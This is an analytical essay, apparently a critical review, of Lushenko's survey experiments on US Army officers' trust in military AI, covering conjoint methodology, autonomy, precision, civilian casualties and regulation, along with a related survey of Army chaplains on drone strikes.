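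An officer may distrust the current version of a weapon but still support adopting the technology, because the military can spend years developing and testing it and later versions should be better. Some officers may support adoption because of their doubts, since soldiers will have to use a system in exercises to find out where it fails.

How odd the gap between support and trust seems also depends on how trust is defined. Kreps and colleagues cite earlier research that defines it as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to something because its intentions or values seem similar to one's own. By that definition, it would be strange to volunteer to fight under a machine's direction without trusting it. But few colonels lead patrols, and the soldiers under the machine's direction would mostly be much more junior. Lushenko's definition concerns only reliable performance, so a person can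 support a machine without trusting it and not contradict themselves.

The gap between support and trust may also reflect how people use the rating scales, since a three for trust and a three for support need not express equally favorable views. Someone might give a five for trust only to a machine that almost never fails, but a five for support to any machine worth buying. There is some evidence for this in the public survey, where the gap was about the same for systems under full human control as for fully autonomous ones. A habit of rating trust more strictly would produce that pattern even if nobody felt any tension between the two answers.

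A habit of using the trust scale strictly should affect every scenario about equally. It would therefore help to know whether the gap between officers' support and trust was larger for minotaur warfare than for the other types. If it was, that habit could not easily account for the difference, and speed or pressure from above would become more likely explanations.

Lushenko also found a gap in the other direction when he surveyed US Army chaplains about drone strikes. The survey varied how strict the targeting rules were and whether the strikes took place in a declared war zone, such as Afghanistan, or an undeclared one, such as Pakistan. On the podcast, he said that chaplains could consider something legitimate but support it less, which he called a "legitimacy paradox." But people can oppose a legitimate strike for many reasons, including that it might not work. If respondents treat trust,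 legitimacy and support as separate questions, neither gap needs a special explanation.

### Distrusted weapons in use

The mismatch between support and trust could cause problems even if the officers' answers are reasonable. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024) cites research showing that military technologies can underdeliver when their users do not trust them, and Lushenko's 2026 article adds that constant intervention can cancel out the benefits of AI.

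Minotaur warfare would be especially vulnerable to this distrust. If officers support it for its speed, rechecking the machine's decisions would defeat the purpose. If an AI assigns a target to an artillery battery in twenty seconds but the battery's officers spend ten minutes confirming it, the target may have moved. Soldiers who doubt a machine's orders might also hesitate when the plan depends on everyone moving together.

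But low trust may not lead to any of this. An officer who rates a system two out of five in a classroom might still follow its advice in combat, when there is little time to think and everyone else is following it. Another might rate it four and still check all of its advice.

Lushenko also asks whether officers might support giving tactical AI some control over nuclear weapons, even though they do not trust it. He concedes that this may seem outlandish and says it needs far more testing. His results give little reason to expect such support. Officers strongly preferred the baseline technology to AI that controlled strategy, and using a nuclear weapon would be one of the most important strategic decisions in any war, even if a small unit fired it.

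Lushenko mainly recommends more testing, clearer doctrine and better education about AI. These could narrow the gap between trust and support, since officers who learn more about a system might trust it more or support it less. More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it, a point Henschke made on the podcast when he distinguished trust in a machine from the machine's trustworthiness. He also warned that trust can become an unquestioning attitude. If an AI often mistakes ambulances for military trucks, officers are right to keep checking its targets, and a training course that persuaded them to stop would get people killed.

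Sparrow cited the airline industry as an example of automation done well. Airlines train people to consider that their instruments may be wrong, and to maintain the skills they need to check them. Officers with similar training might well still rate their support for an AI system higher than their trust in it.

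## Human control, precision and strikes: the features that change officers' trust

Officers may distrust an AI weapon because it makes mistakes, because of what the military uses it for, or because nobody controls it. The four-scenario experiment varied only the level of decision and who was in control, so it could not separate most of these reasons. Lushenko's conjoint experiment, also from October 2023, varied nine features at once, which let him estimate how much each changed trust.

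Officers trusted AI more when it was very precise, when people and machines shared control, and when it was used for something other than strikes. Each difference was less than half a point on the five-point scale.

### Nine scenarios with nine features

Nearly 100 officers each rated nine scenarios. Every scenario opened with the same large war and then listed nine features. Four of them described the technology itself:

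- Platform: ground, air or space
- Purpose: strikes, intelligence collection, communications relay or protection
- Precision: moderate, substantial or maximum
- Autonomy: manual, mixed-initiative or full

The other five were the number of civilians killed, the number of soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, the type of regulation and another country that had adopted the technology.

Software picked one level of each feature at random, with every level equally likely. An officer might read about a satellite that collects intelligence under shared control, and then about a drone that strikes targets by itself. Even without the two features about deaths, these levels allow 5,832 combinations, but the officers gave only a little over 800 ratings.

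Lushenko did not need a rating for every combination of features. Because the software chose each feature independently, the fully autonomous systems had roughly the same mix of platforms, purposes and casualties as the systems under shared control. If officers trusted the fully autonomous systems less on average, autonomy is the likely reason. Ordinary survey experiments cannot isolate the parts of a complicated scenario in this way. Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto set out to solve that problem in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014).

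Randomly combining features can produce strange scenarios, such as Lushenko's example of a communications relay that causes civilian casualties. He argues that such scenarios resemble real military planning, in which people lack information and may not understand how an AI works. This defense is weak because a planner who knows little about a relay still doesn't expect it to kill anyone. The strange scenarios matter because each feature's estimated effect is an average over all the other features, as de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai explain. If officers care more about autonomy in realistic scenarios than in strange ones, the average will understate how much they care about it in practice.

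Lushenko also included an attention check and used completion times of one and ten minutes as his lower and upper bounds. The lower bound is lenient, since someone who finished in a minute would have had less than seven seconds for each scenario. He showed officers the same scenario before and after the other nine, and their two answers agreed 87 percent of the time, which is better evidence that they were paying attention. He reports that his results held when he accounted for attentiveness and consistency.

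### Marginal means and AMCEs

For each level of each feature, Lushenko calculated a marginal mean. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes this as how favorably people view profiles with a given feature, ignoring all their other features. If Y is the rating, A is the feature and ℓ is one of its levels, then

MM(ℓ) = E(Y | A = ℓ)

E means the average, and the vertical line means "among scenarios where." To get the marginal mean for full autonomy, Lushenko averaged all the zero-to-one ratings of fully autonomous systems, which made up about a third of the total.

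The average marginal component effect, or AMCE, is the average change in the rating when one feature switches from a baseline level, ℓ₀, to another level. Adapted to ratings, the definition in Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, is

AMCE(ℓ) = average over all b of { Ȳ(ℓ, b) − Ȳ(ℓ₀, b) }

Here b is a combination of the other eight features, and Ȳ is the average rating that the officers would give to a scenario. In other words, one would keep the other eight features fixed, switch the ninth, record the change and repeat this for every combination. Nobody can run that many comparisons, but with independent random assignment the AMCE equals the difference between two marginal means:

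AMCE(ℓ) = MM(ℓ) − MM(ℓ₀)

This shortcut assumes that earlier scenarios don't affect later ratings. That may not be quite true, since an officer who has just read about a thousand civilian deaths might rate the next system more generously.

Lushenko estimated all the AMCEs together in a linear regression. He describes an AMCE as a change in the probability that officers trust AI, which is misleading because his officers gave ratings. In a typical conjoint experiment, people choose between two options, and the AMCE is a change in the probability of choosing one. In his study, an AMCE of −.09 means that the average rating was .09 lower on the zero-to-one scale, not that nine percent fewer officers trusted the technology.

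Nine ratings from one officer contain less information than one rating each from nine officers. An officer who dislikes machines, for example, may give almost everything a two. Treating those ratings as if they came from nine people would count one person's dislike nine times and probably make the margins of error too small. Lushenko therefore clustered his standard errors by respondent, which allows ratings from the same officer to be related and treats only different officers as independent.

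Hainmueller and colleagues recommended this method, and *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) uses it in simulations where each respondent has a personal tendency that affects all their answers. Such tendencies are a bigger problem for the averages than for comparisons between features, because a harsh rater gives low ratings to both supervised and unsupervised systems.

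### What a difference of .09 means

Fully autonomous systems had a marginal mean of .59, compared with .68 for mixed-initiative systems, in which people and machines share control. With mixed-initiative autonomy as the baseline, the AMCE of full autonomy is .59 − .68 = −.09. Lushenko's regression gives the same figure (p < .001), so a difference this large would be very unlikely if autonomy had no effect.

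Multiplying each average by four and adding one converts it to the original scale. Full autonomy then averages 3.36 and mixed-initiative autonomy 3.72, a difference of about a third of a point. Lowering 36 of every 100 ratings by one point would produce a gap of that size.

Both averages are above three, the midpoint between strong distrust and strong trust. Officers trusted fully autonomous systems less than shared control, but on average they did not distrust them. The 95 percent confidence interval for full autonomy runs from .56 to .62, entirely above the middle of a scale with a midpoint of .5.

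An average marginal component effect (AMCE) alone can't show how favorable officers are toward a feature, because it only compares that feature with a baseline. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, warn that researchers often use AMCEs to describe favorability anyway. If Lushenko had made full autonomy the baseline, he would have reported +.09 for shared control and no negative number, even though the officers' opinions would have been the same. Leeper and colleagues suggest reporting marginal means, which Lushenko does.

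His marginal means don't fit well with his emphasis on skepticism. The three levels of precision each appeared in about a third of the scenarios, and their marginal means average .64, so the average rating across the experiment was about 3.6 out of five. Of the averages he gives in the text, only the one for systems that kill the most civilians is below the midpoint. However, the overall average depends on the scenarios he wrote, and including more deadly outcomes would have lowered it.

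### Precision, purpose and platform

The table shows the results for purpose, precision and autonomy. Lushenko does not give averages for strikes or manual operation in the text, but readers can estimate them from his other numbers. For example, intelligence collection averaged .68 and had an AMCE of .07 compared with strikes, so strikes averaged about .61.

| Feature | Level | Marginal mean (95% interval) | On the 1–5 scale | Difference from baseline |
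|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strikes (baseline) | about .61 | 3.4 | – |
| | Protection | .66 (.62–.69) | 3.6 | +.05 |
| | Intelligence collection | .68 (.64–.72) | 3.7 | +.07 |
| Precision | Moderate (baseline) | .59 (.56–.63) | 3.4 | – |
| | Substantial | .62 (.59–.65) | 3.5 | +.03 |
| | Maximum | .70 (.67–.73) | 3.8 | +.11 |
| Autonomy | Mixed-initiative (baseline) | .68 (.65–.71) | 3.7 | – |
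| | Manual | about .64 | 3.6 | about −.04 |
| | Full | .59 (.56–.62) | 3.4 | −.09 |

Precision made the biggest difference of these three, raising officers' ratings by 0.44 points on the five-point scale from the lowest level to the highest. Lushenko took the precision levels from the earlier survey of the public by Kreps and colleagues, who described moderate precision as being correct 85 percent of the time, substantial as 90 percent and maximum as 99 percent. The public's ratings rose by nearly 0.4 points over the same range, a similar increase to the officers'.

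Raising precision from 85 to 90 percent increased trust by .03, which could be chance, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent increased trust by .08. Officers may have been thinking about the mistakes that remain. In 100 identifications, a system makes 15 mistakes at 85 percent precision, ten at 90 percent and one at 99 percent. One officer wanted precision above 95 percent for strike systems "without a human to hold accountable." Someone with that rule would have little reason to prefer 90 percent to 85.

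Precision is the share of a machine's identifications that are right, which is narrower than what officers may have assumed. It doesn't count what the machine misses. If a system reports ten tanks and all ten are tanks, its precision is perfect even if it missed ninety others. Kreps and colleagues told their respondents how many false positives the model produced and how often it was "correct," which sounds more like overall accuracy. If Lushenko used the same wording, some officers probably thought they were rating a system that rarely makes any kind of mistake. It is also unclear what would count as a false positive for a communications relay.

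Purpose mattered less. Officers trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, by .07, or a little over a quarter of a point, and this held when Lushenko controlled for variables such as political ideology. The difference for protection, .05, is less certain because it is significant only at the 10 percent level, which Lushenko uses as his threshold. He estimated more than twenty AMCEs across the nine features, so about two would pass that threshold by chance even if none of the features mattered. The main results for precision and autonomy pass a much stricter threshold.

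The experiment may understate how much purpose matters in a real war. Lushenko varied civilian deaths separately, so he compares strike and intelligence systems that kill the same number of civilians on average. If officers distrust AI strikes because they expect more civilian deaths, that would show mainly in their reaction to the number of deaths. The experiment may also understate the effect of precision, since a weapon that misidentifies fewer targets should also kill fewer civilians. The .11 is what precision adds when the number of deaths stays the same.

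Platform made no meaningful difference to officers' trust. Lushenko had expected them to trust ground systems most, because ground combat is vivid and leaders tend to give vivid information more weight. But average trust was around .65 for ground, air and space systems alike, and one officer wrote that the domain was "unimportant." The experiment could easily have missed a difference of a tenth of a point, though not one as large as the effect of precision.

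This result doesn't contradict Schneider and Macdonald's finding that troops preferred crewed aircraft to drones when soldiers were under fire. The platform feature specified only where the technology operated, not whether anyone was on board or whether friendly troops were in danger nearby.

### Shared control and the loop

Officers trusted systems under shared control most, manually operated systems less, and fully autonomous systems least, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. Each level of autonomy appeared in about a third of the scenarios, so the mean of the three averages should be close to the overall average of .64. That puts trust in manually operated systems at about .64 too, roughly halfway between the other two.

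Lushenko concludes that officers want AI to assist human judgment but don't want to hand decisions over to it. This is plausible, but the manual setting is hard to interpret. Kreps and colleagues, whose autonomy scale he used, defined it as human control with no machine assistance or involvement, which is close to a contradiction for an AI-enabled technology. Some officers may have rated the manual setting lower because they saw no point in it, or because they thought people would perform worse without help.

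Mixed-initiative autonomy also differs from having a human "on the loop," who supervises the machine throughout. Kreps and colleagues described mixed-initiative autonomy as an on/off switch between human and machine control. A system with such a switch might have no supervisor once the machine takes over, and it might do nothing while the person is in charge. Their description leaves open who decides when to switch.

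The Navy's Phalanx gun, which a sailor can switch to automatic mode, is a fairly good example of mixed-initiative control. C-RAM has no clear counterpart in the survey. It finds targets by itself, so it isn't manually operated, but an operator must authorize each engagement rather than just switch automatic mode on or off.

This gap matters because some officers seemed to want that kind of approval. One wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision." An officer with this view might trust a system like C-RAM more than any system in the survey, and might reject a supervised system that fires unless someone stops it. The experiment can't show which of these two kinds of system officers trust more.

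Lushenko's wording blurs the difference between a human "in the loop" and one "on the loop." In his 2024 article for the Modern War Institute, he says "not fully autonomous" means that humans supervise the technology. In the 2026 article, he uses "on the loop" for semi-autonomous drones whose algorithms make recommendations that people supervise. If a person has to accept each recommendation before the drone fires, most specialists would say that the human is *in* the loop. A clearer experiment would describe who does what, for example "the system fires unless the operator stops it within ten seconds."

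### Fully autonomous strikes

Lushenko also tested whether the effect of autonomy depends on what the AI is used for. He reports that combining full autonomy with strikes reduced trust by .12 (p < .01). In 2024 he wrote that trust "reduces sharply" when machines carry out lethal operations autonomously.

It is not obvious what the .12 measures. It could be an extra penalty, on top of the effect that full autonomy has on other uses. In that case, taking a strike system from shared control to full autonomy would lower trust by about .18, or 0.7 points on the five-point scale, compared with about .06 for other uses. (These estimates assume four equally common purposes and an average effect of −.09.)

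But .12 could also be the whole effect of moving a strike system from shared control to full autonomy. The drop for other uses would then be about .08, so autonomy would matter only slightly more for strikes. This reading fits Lushenko's baselines, which were strikes and mixed-initiative autonomy. In a standard regression with interactions between the two features, the coefficient for full autonomy would apply only to strikes.

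His other figures also fit it. He reports that with mixed-initiative autonomy, trust was .10 higher for intelligence collection and .11 higher for both communications relay and protection. These look like comparisons with strikes under shared control. Leeper and colleagues point out that interactions in a regression are sensitive to the choice of baseline, which makes figures like these easy to misread.

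Officers trusted AI strikes less when no human was involved. They may object to autonomy more in strikes than in other uses, but if its effect on trust differs by only about .04 between the two, chance could easily explain the difference. About one scenario in twelve described a fully autonomous strike system, so the strike result is based on roughly 70 ratings, compared with nearly 300 for full autonomy overall.

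If the separate effects simply add up, and casualties and the remaining features are at their average levels, trust in a fully autonomous strike system with moderate precision would average about .51, or 3.0 out of five. Trust in an intelligence system with maximum precision and shared control would average about .78, or 4.1. The first average would be a little lower if officers do object to autonomy more in strikes. These estimates suggest that officers may be neutral about one military AI system and quite trusting of another, and that a general question about "trust in AI" would not capture this difference.

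### Battlefield or war room

Lushenko first described this experiment as a study of the battlefield and later as a study of strategic advice. Lushenko published the battlefield version with the Modern War Institute on January 16, 2024, and republished it with the Brookings Institution six days later. The strategic version had appeared by June 2025, in an abstract Lushenko wrote for a British conference.

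The journal article appeared in January 2026 in a special issue on AI and the decision to go to war. The Modern War Institute republished the battlefield version that same month in *The Autonomy Papers*, a collection about autonomous systems in future combat.

The scenarios fit the battlefield description much better. Officers did not read about a president asking an AI whether to attack, or a general using one to compare strategies. The war in the scenario has already begun, although the journal article says it provides the first experimental evidence of military trust in AI "during crisis escalation." Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the pressures of a crisis, such as anxiety and lack of sleep.

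He gives several reasons why the results should still apply to strategy. Ground forces can decide the outcome of a large war, so how the Army uses AI has strategic consequences. Senior officers also have to connect individual battles to campaigns and to the aims of the war, and he thinks they probably weigh the same considerations at each level. He adds that a study of senior British officers by Miron and colleagues found similar considerations across levels, though its title, *Integrating Human Augmentation in the Defence Sphere*, suggests a somewhat different subject. He suggests that scholars who disagree add explicitly strategic scenarios to his survey, such as deterring an enemy or ending a war.

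That would be a good test, but whoever says the results are about strategy should have to show it. A weapon can affect the outcome of a war without giving strategic advice. Otherwise, nearly every question about weapons would count as a question about strategic decision-making.

His argument about common considerations is stronger for some features than for others. An officer who wants a person to approve each strike might well want a person to approve a war plan too. Precision is harder to apply to strategic advice. Investigators can check whether a vehicle was a tank, but they can't calculate a comparable error rate for advice on when to open negotiations, because nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. The distinction between ground, air and space platforms doesn't apply to a strategic adviser.

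Officers might also weigh the same factors at every level of decision but reach different conclusions. Lushenko cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. His four-scenario experiment, which, unlike this one, varied the level of decision, found the least trust in machines that control strategy. So even if precision and human control matter at every level, the average of .59 for fully autonomous systems in the present experiment is not a good estimate of how far officers would trust an AI to run a war.

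Lushenko preregistered the study, filing a plan before he collected the data. That plan would be the best evidence of which level he originally meant to study, but it would not change what the officers read. Their ratings are better evidence about AI systems that an army might use in a major war than about advice to the people directing the war.

### Full autonomy and minotaur warfare

Officers in the four-scenario experiment supported minotaur warfare, in which machines control tactical decisions, more than any other type. This may seem to conflict with the conjoint experiment, in which officers trusted fully autonomous systems least.

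The two results differ partly because Lushenko's conjoint experiment measured only trust, while the minotaur warfare result concerns support. The drop in trust was also modest. An officer who rates their trust in a fully autonomous system at three out of five instead of four may still want the Army to have it.

The two kinds of machine control also differ in whether a person can stop a mistake. An artillery crew that receives its targets from a machine could refuse to fire if the target looked like a hospital, but nobody has that chance with a fully autonomous weapon. Officers who want that safeguard could reasonably prefer the minotaur. But Lushenko also put "killer robots" in his category of machine oversight, so some officers in the minotaur group may have pictured a weapon with no crew.

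The two experiments also made different comparisons. The conjoint experiment compared full autonomy with shared control, while the other compared minotaur warfare with the baseline group's unspecified technology. If many officers in the baseline group imagined an AI making strategic decisions, a tactical system would look better by comparison, whether a human or a machine controlled it.

A machine's purpose may also matter. Lushenko cites a 2016 study by Horowitz that found more public support for autonomous weapons when they protected soldiers. An officer might accept a machine that shoots down missiles faster than a crew could, but not one that hunts for people in a town. The conjoint experiment included both protection and strikes, so Lushenko could compare trust in autonomous systems for each. If he also asked officers whether they supported each system, he could see whether they make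 an exception for machines that defend their own troops.

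## Civilian deaths, soldiers saved and legal oversight

Five of the nine features in Lushenko's conjoint experiment concerned the results of using AI, its regulation and its adoption by another country, rather than the technology itself. Civilian deaths changed officers' trust more than any other feature. Regulation also affected trust. Lushenko emphasizes international rules, but officers trusted AI about as much under US rules.

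### Four levels of casualties

Lushenko used the same ranges for civilians killed and soldiers saved: 0–2, 20–22, 200–220 and 1,000–2,000. He based them on Dill and Schubiger's 2021 study of attitudes toward the use of force. He compared 20–22 soldiers to about half a platoon and 200–220 to an infantry company.

The survey's higher levels of civilian deaths are very high for one weapon. *Chaplains and the legitimacy of drone warfare* (Lushenko and Carter, 2025) cites an estimate that 51 US drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2009 killed 269 to 461 civilians. The survey's second-highest level is not far below the toll of all those strikes combined. But the officers were reading about a large war against a peer adversary, and the introduction to the scenarios gave no time period, so one officer may have pictured a single disastrous strike and another several years of fighting.

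The table shows the main results. Figures marked "about" are estimates from the other numbers.

| Feature | Level | Marginal mean (95% interval) | On the 1–5 scale | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 0–2 (baseline) | about .78 | 4.1 | – |
| | 1,000–2,000 | .47 (.43–.50) | 2.9 | −.31 |
| Soldiers saved | 0–2 (baseline) | .58 (.54–.61) | 3.3 | – |
| | 20–22 | about .62 | 3.5 | +.04 (not significant) |
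| Contribution to the mission | Medium (baseline) | about .62 | 3.5 | – |
| | High | .67 (.64–.70) | 3.7 | +.05 |
| Regulation | None (baseline) | about .58 | 3.3 | – |
| | US | .66 (.63–.69) | 3.6 | about +.08 |
| | International | .67 (.64–.70) | 3.7 | +.09 |

Going from the lowest to the highest level of civilian deaths cut trust by .31 (p < .001), or about one and a quarter points on the five-point scale. This was almost three times the effect of going from the lowest to the highest precision, partly because the two levels of civilian deaths were so far apart. A survey that compared two deaths with ten would surely have found a smaller effect, and one that compared a working weapon with a useless one might have found a larger effect for precision.

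Still, little else in the survey could offset the effect of so many deaths. If the separate effects can be added, high mission success and international regulation together would make up for less than half of the drop.

The average rating for the deadliest systems, .47, is just below the midpoint, and its confidence interval reaches .50. On the original scale it is 2.9 out of five, a mild response to systems that kill at least a thousand civilians. Some of these systems also saved a thousand soldiers, which may have raised the ratings. Some officers may also have rated only how reliably the technology would perform.

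### Where the thresholds lie

Lushenko is inconsistent about how many civilian deaths it takes to change officers' trust in AI. In one passage, he puts the threshold at 200–220 for both civilians killed and soldiers saved. Later, when he considers casualties together with mission success, he writes that officers trusted AI less if it killed more than 20–22 civilians, however much it contributed to the mission. They typically trusted it only if it made a high contribution and saved more than 200–220 soldiers.

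The two civilian thresholds may describe the same result. The survey had no level between 22 and 200 deaths, so "more than 20–22" means at least 200 in practice. The data can't show where in that gap trust starts to fall.

Lushenko seems to be describing significant increases and decreases in trust. Neither number marks the point at which trust turns into distrust. The average rating across the whole experiment was about .64, so the two middle levels of civilian deaths must average about .65. Unless officers preferred more deaths to fewer, even systems that killed 200–220 civilians therefore averaged slightly above the midpoint. Systems that saved 0–2 soldiers averaged .58, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that officers typically trust AI only if it saves hundreds.

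He also concludes that officers expect to lose at least 20–22 soldiers in a war. This appears to rest on the finding that saving 20–22 soldiers instead of 0–2 raised trust by only .04, which was not statistically significant. But that doesn't show that officers were indifferent to those lives, and the scenarios gave the number of soldiers saved, not the number lost. In a war that might kill tens of thousands, saving about 20 soldiers may be too small a benefit to change officers' trust in a weapon.

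### One officer's ratio

The officer who objected to killing a thousand or more civilians to save at most two soldiers was also "willing to accept civilian casualties if it saves at least as many US soldiers." Taken literally, this means that 200 civilian deaths would be acceptable to save 200 soldiers but not to save 20. Civilian deaths and soldiers saved each had four levels, and ten of the 16 combinations would be acceptable under this rule.

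If everyone had followed this rule, civilian deaths and soldiers saved would have had equal and opposite effects. People following it would accept every combination with the fewest civilian deaths but only a quarter of those with the most. They would also accept every combination with the most soldiers saved but only a quarter of those with the fewest.

Over the full range, civilian deaths seem to have affected officers' trust in AI at least twice as much as soldiers saved. Killing 1,000–2,000 civilians lowered trust by .31. Saving the same number of soldiers could have raised it by only about .10 to .15, given the overall average of .64 and assuming that officers did not trust AI less for saving more soldiers. Lushenko writes that the two effects were similar in size, though he adds that civilian deaths mattered more.

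As a group, the officers seem to have given civilians more weight than the one-for-one rule does. Perhaps some used a stricter ratio, and others rejected any system that killed a thousand civilians, whatever it achieved. Lushenko could check this by comparing the 16 combinations directly, although each would have only about 50 ratings.

The law of war prohibits attacks that commanders expect to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage, but it sets no ratio of civilians to soldiers. The survey's closest measure of military advantage was the contribution to the mission, which had a much smaller effect on trust. A high contribution raised trust by .05 compared with a medium one, or by .04 with controls (p < .05 for both). Average trust seems to have been about the same for low and medium contributions, although one officer wanted "at least medium." However, these labels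 are vague, and an officer can picture a thousand civilian deaths more easily than a "high" contribution.

Some research on the public has similar findings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of studies of public attitudes, describes a Japanese survey in which respondents put avoiding civilian casualties ahead of avoiding military ones. In a 2015 US experiment also covered by the review, support for autonomous weapons was 61 percent when they protected US soldiers and worked better than the alternatives, and 41 percent when they were for offensive use and worked no better. Concern for soldiers may explain only part of that gap, since the weapons' effectiveness also differed.

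### Concern in a survey and restraint in war

Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, two scholars of the ethics of war, argue that autonomous weapons "erode moral constraints" on killing. Lushenko says his results contradict this claim, because officers trusted AI less when it killed more civilians and seemed to accept that soldiers must take risks.

The results are evidence against a crude version of the argument, that officers stop caring about civilians once a machine does the killing. But Renic and Schwarz are concerned with what happens to people who use these weapons. An officer in a classroom can sincerely object to a thousand deaths and still approve strike after strike in a war, especially if the software makes each one look routine.

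The survey also made the moral choice unusually clear, because officers read the number of civilian deaths before giving their rating. A commander has only an estimate before a strike, which may come from the same software that suggested the target, and may never learn how many people died.

The officers also knew which answer reflected well on them, since the military trains them to protect civilians. Lushenko argues that a conjoint design reduces the pressure to give acceptable answers, presumably because so many features change at once that no single one stands out. That is plausible for a difference between US and international regulation, but less so for a thousand civilian deaths.

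A more basic problem is that every scenario involved AI, so the experiment had no baseline for judging whether AI "erodes" restraint. To test this, researchers would need to describe the same deaths from a conventional weapon and see whether officers reacted more strongly. Lushenko's existing data allow a partial test. If autonomy makes people care less about civilians, a high death toll should lower trust less for fully autonomous systems than for manually operated ones.

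Lushenko thinks his findings also contradict T. X. Hammes and David Deptula, two defenders of autonomous weapons who he says dismiss moral concerns as fairly unimportant. This is an odd description of Hammes, because Lushenko earlier cites him as arguing that the military has a duty to use AI to reduce civilian casualties. Someone with that view could welcome the survey's results, since the officers trusted AI most when it killed few civilians.

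Other researchers have begun to study decisions more directly. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, uses a realistic replica of AI targeting software to examine how AI is changing military decisions. Such an experiment could vary the software's estimate of how many civilians a strike would kill and record which strikes officers approve. The officers would not be making these decisions in war, but their approvals would be a closer measure of restraint than trust ratings are.

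### US rules and international rules

Officers trusted AI more under international regulation than under no regulation, by .09 (p < .01), or by .10 with controls (p < .001). Their trust rose by about as much when people shared control with the machine instead of leaving it fully autonomous. Officers also preferred more regulation when the AI was expected to contribute more to the mission.

Lushenko interprets the result as support for his prediction that trust would be strongest under international regulation. He writes that "especially international regulation" shaped officers' trust, and advises leaders to explain how US policy on autonomous weapons agrees with or departs from international law.

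The .09, however, is the difference between international rules and no rules. His prediction also requires officers to trust AI more under international rules than under US ones, but average trust was .67 under international rules and .66 under US rules. That difference is 0.04 points on the five-point scale, and he acknowledges that it is not statistically significant. US rules alone raised trust by about .08 compared with no rules. The simplest reading is that officers want military AI to be regulated and don't much mind who regulates it.

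The experiment could have missed a small preference for international rules. One officer who trusted US oversight still wanted international oversight, to ensure the military followed international law and not just domestic law. Another wrote more generally that a lack of oversight "significantly lowered my trust." If many officers shared the first officer's view, others must have leaned toward US rules, because the averages were almost the same.

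It is also unclear what officers thought international regulation meant. They had a real example of US regulation in Directive 3000.09, but no treaty dealt specifically with autonomous weapons in October 2023. The general law of war would have applied in every scenario, including those with "no regulation." In his 2024 article, Lushenko reports that officers trust AI more when its use "aligns with international law." That goes beyond what he tested, because he varied the type of regulation but not whether the Army complied with it, and armies sometimes break rules that bind them.

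Officers might trust regulated systems more because regulators require testing, which would make the systems more reliable. That explanation would fit Lushenko's definition of trust. He suggests another reason, that international oversight can spread responsibility when something goes wrong, particularly when civilians die. An officer who welcomes oversight for that reason may not expect the system to work any better. A future survey could separate these motives by describing one regulator that tests weapons and another that only authorizes their use.

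### Congress and other countries' adoption

Lushenko also found that officers who favored congressional approval for military AI trusted it more (β = .14). He concludes that approval by Congress increases trust, perhaps because it would help protect commanders from blame for accidents.

This is much weaker evidence than the result for regulation. Officers gave their opinion on congressional approval after rating the scenarios, and it was not one of the randomized features. Trust may therefore have influenced that opinion, as it may have influenced their belief in an arms race. The link is significant only at the 10 percent level, and he found it while checking several characteristics and beliefs, which makes a chance result more likely. Each officer has only one opinion about Congress, so the comparison is among nearly 100 people rather than the more than 800 ratings.

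Lushenko and Carter found no such link when they asked US Army chaplains a similar question. Chaplains who thought Congress should authorize the use of drones abroad did not rate drone strikes as significantly more or less legal or moral. This doesn't refute the result for officers, since drones are a different technology and legality differs from trust, but it gives no reason to think the link is general.

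The scenarios also named another country that had adopted the technology: China, Russia, France, Turkey, Israel or Saudi Arabia. Lushenko expected officers to trust AI more if an adversary used it too, but the country named made no meaningful difference to their trust. Virtually all officers identified China and Russia as adversaries, and France and Israel as allies or partners, so confusion about who the adversaries were does not explain the result.

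Officers' reasons for and against trusting a technology may have canceled each other out. Adoption by China could suggest that a technology works, but one officer worried that China might also have developed ways to counter it. Some other officers felt less confident when adversaries had the technology. Each country appeared in only about a sixth of the scenarios, so the experiment might also have missed a modest difference between any two countries.

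### Legal and moral judgments among chaplains

A single trust rating can't show whether an officer objects to a weapon because it seems unlawful or because it seems immoral. Lushenko and Carter asked about legality and morality separately in a February 2024 survey of 283 US Army chaplains. The survey was about drone strikes on terrorists, not AI, and chaplains advise commanders on moral questions but don't order strikes.

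Each chaplain read one of five randomly assigned descriptions of US drone strikes. Four combined one of two targeting standards with one of two types of theater. Under the "near-certainty" standard, commanders approved strikes that were likely to cause no civilian casualties, while the "reasonable-certainty" standard allowed some. In a "declared" theater, the United Nations had sanctioned the conflict and US troops were on the ground, while neither was true in an "undeclared" theater. The control group read only that the US military had used drones to strike terrorists abroad since the September 11 attacks.

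Chaplains then rated, on a scale from one to five, how legal and rightful the strikes were and how much they supported them. The averages below come from Lushenko and Carter's simplest regressions.

| Description of the strikes | Legal | Morally right |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Declared theater, near certainty | 4.69 | 4.67 |
| Declared theater, reasonable certainty | 4.27 | 4.09 |
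| Undeclared theater, near certainty | 3.59 | 4.02 |
| Undeclared theater, reasonable certainty | 3.68 | 3.67 |

Chaplains' ratings of legality and morality usually moved together, but not for strikes in undeclared theaters under the stricter standard. Compared with the control group, chaplains rated these strikes 0.76 points lower on legality (p < .001) and 0.32 points lower on morality, though the morality difference was not statistically significant. In undeclared theaters, the stricter standard raised morality ratings by about a third of a point but did not raise legality ratings, apparently because protecting civilians did not make up for the missing UN approval.

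As with the officers' ratings of mosaic and singleton warfare, this alone does not prove that the two drops differ, but here the gap is probably real. Every chaplain answered both questions, which makes the comparison more precise. By a rough calculation, the gap would be statistically significant if the two ratings correlated at about .4 or higher. For strikes in declared theaters under the stricter standard, the correlation was .77, the highest of any group.

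The wording may have produced some of the gap, because telling people that the United Nations has not approved a conflict strongly suggests that strikes there may be illegal. Each theater's description also combined UN approval with the presence of US troops, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered. A strike can be lawful without UN approval, for instance if the local government consents to it, but the scenarios did not mention consent.

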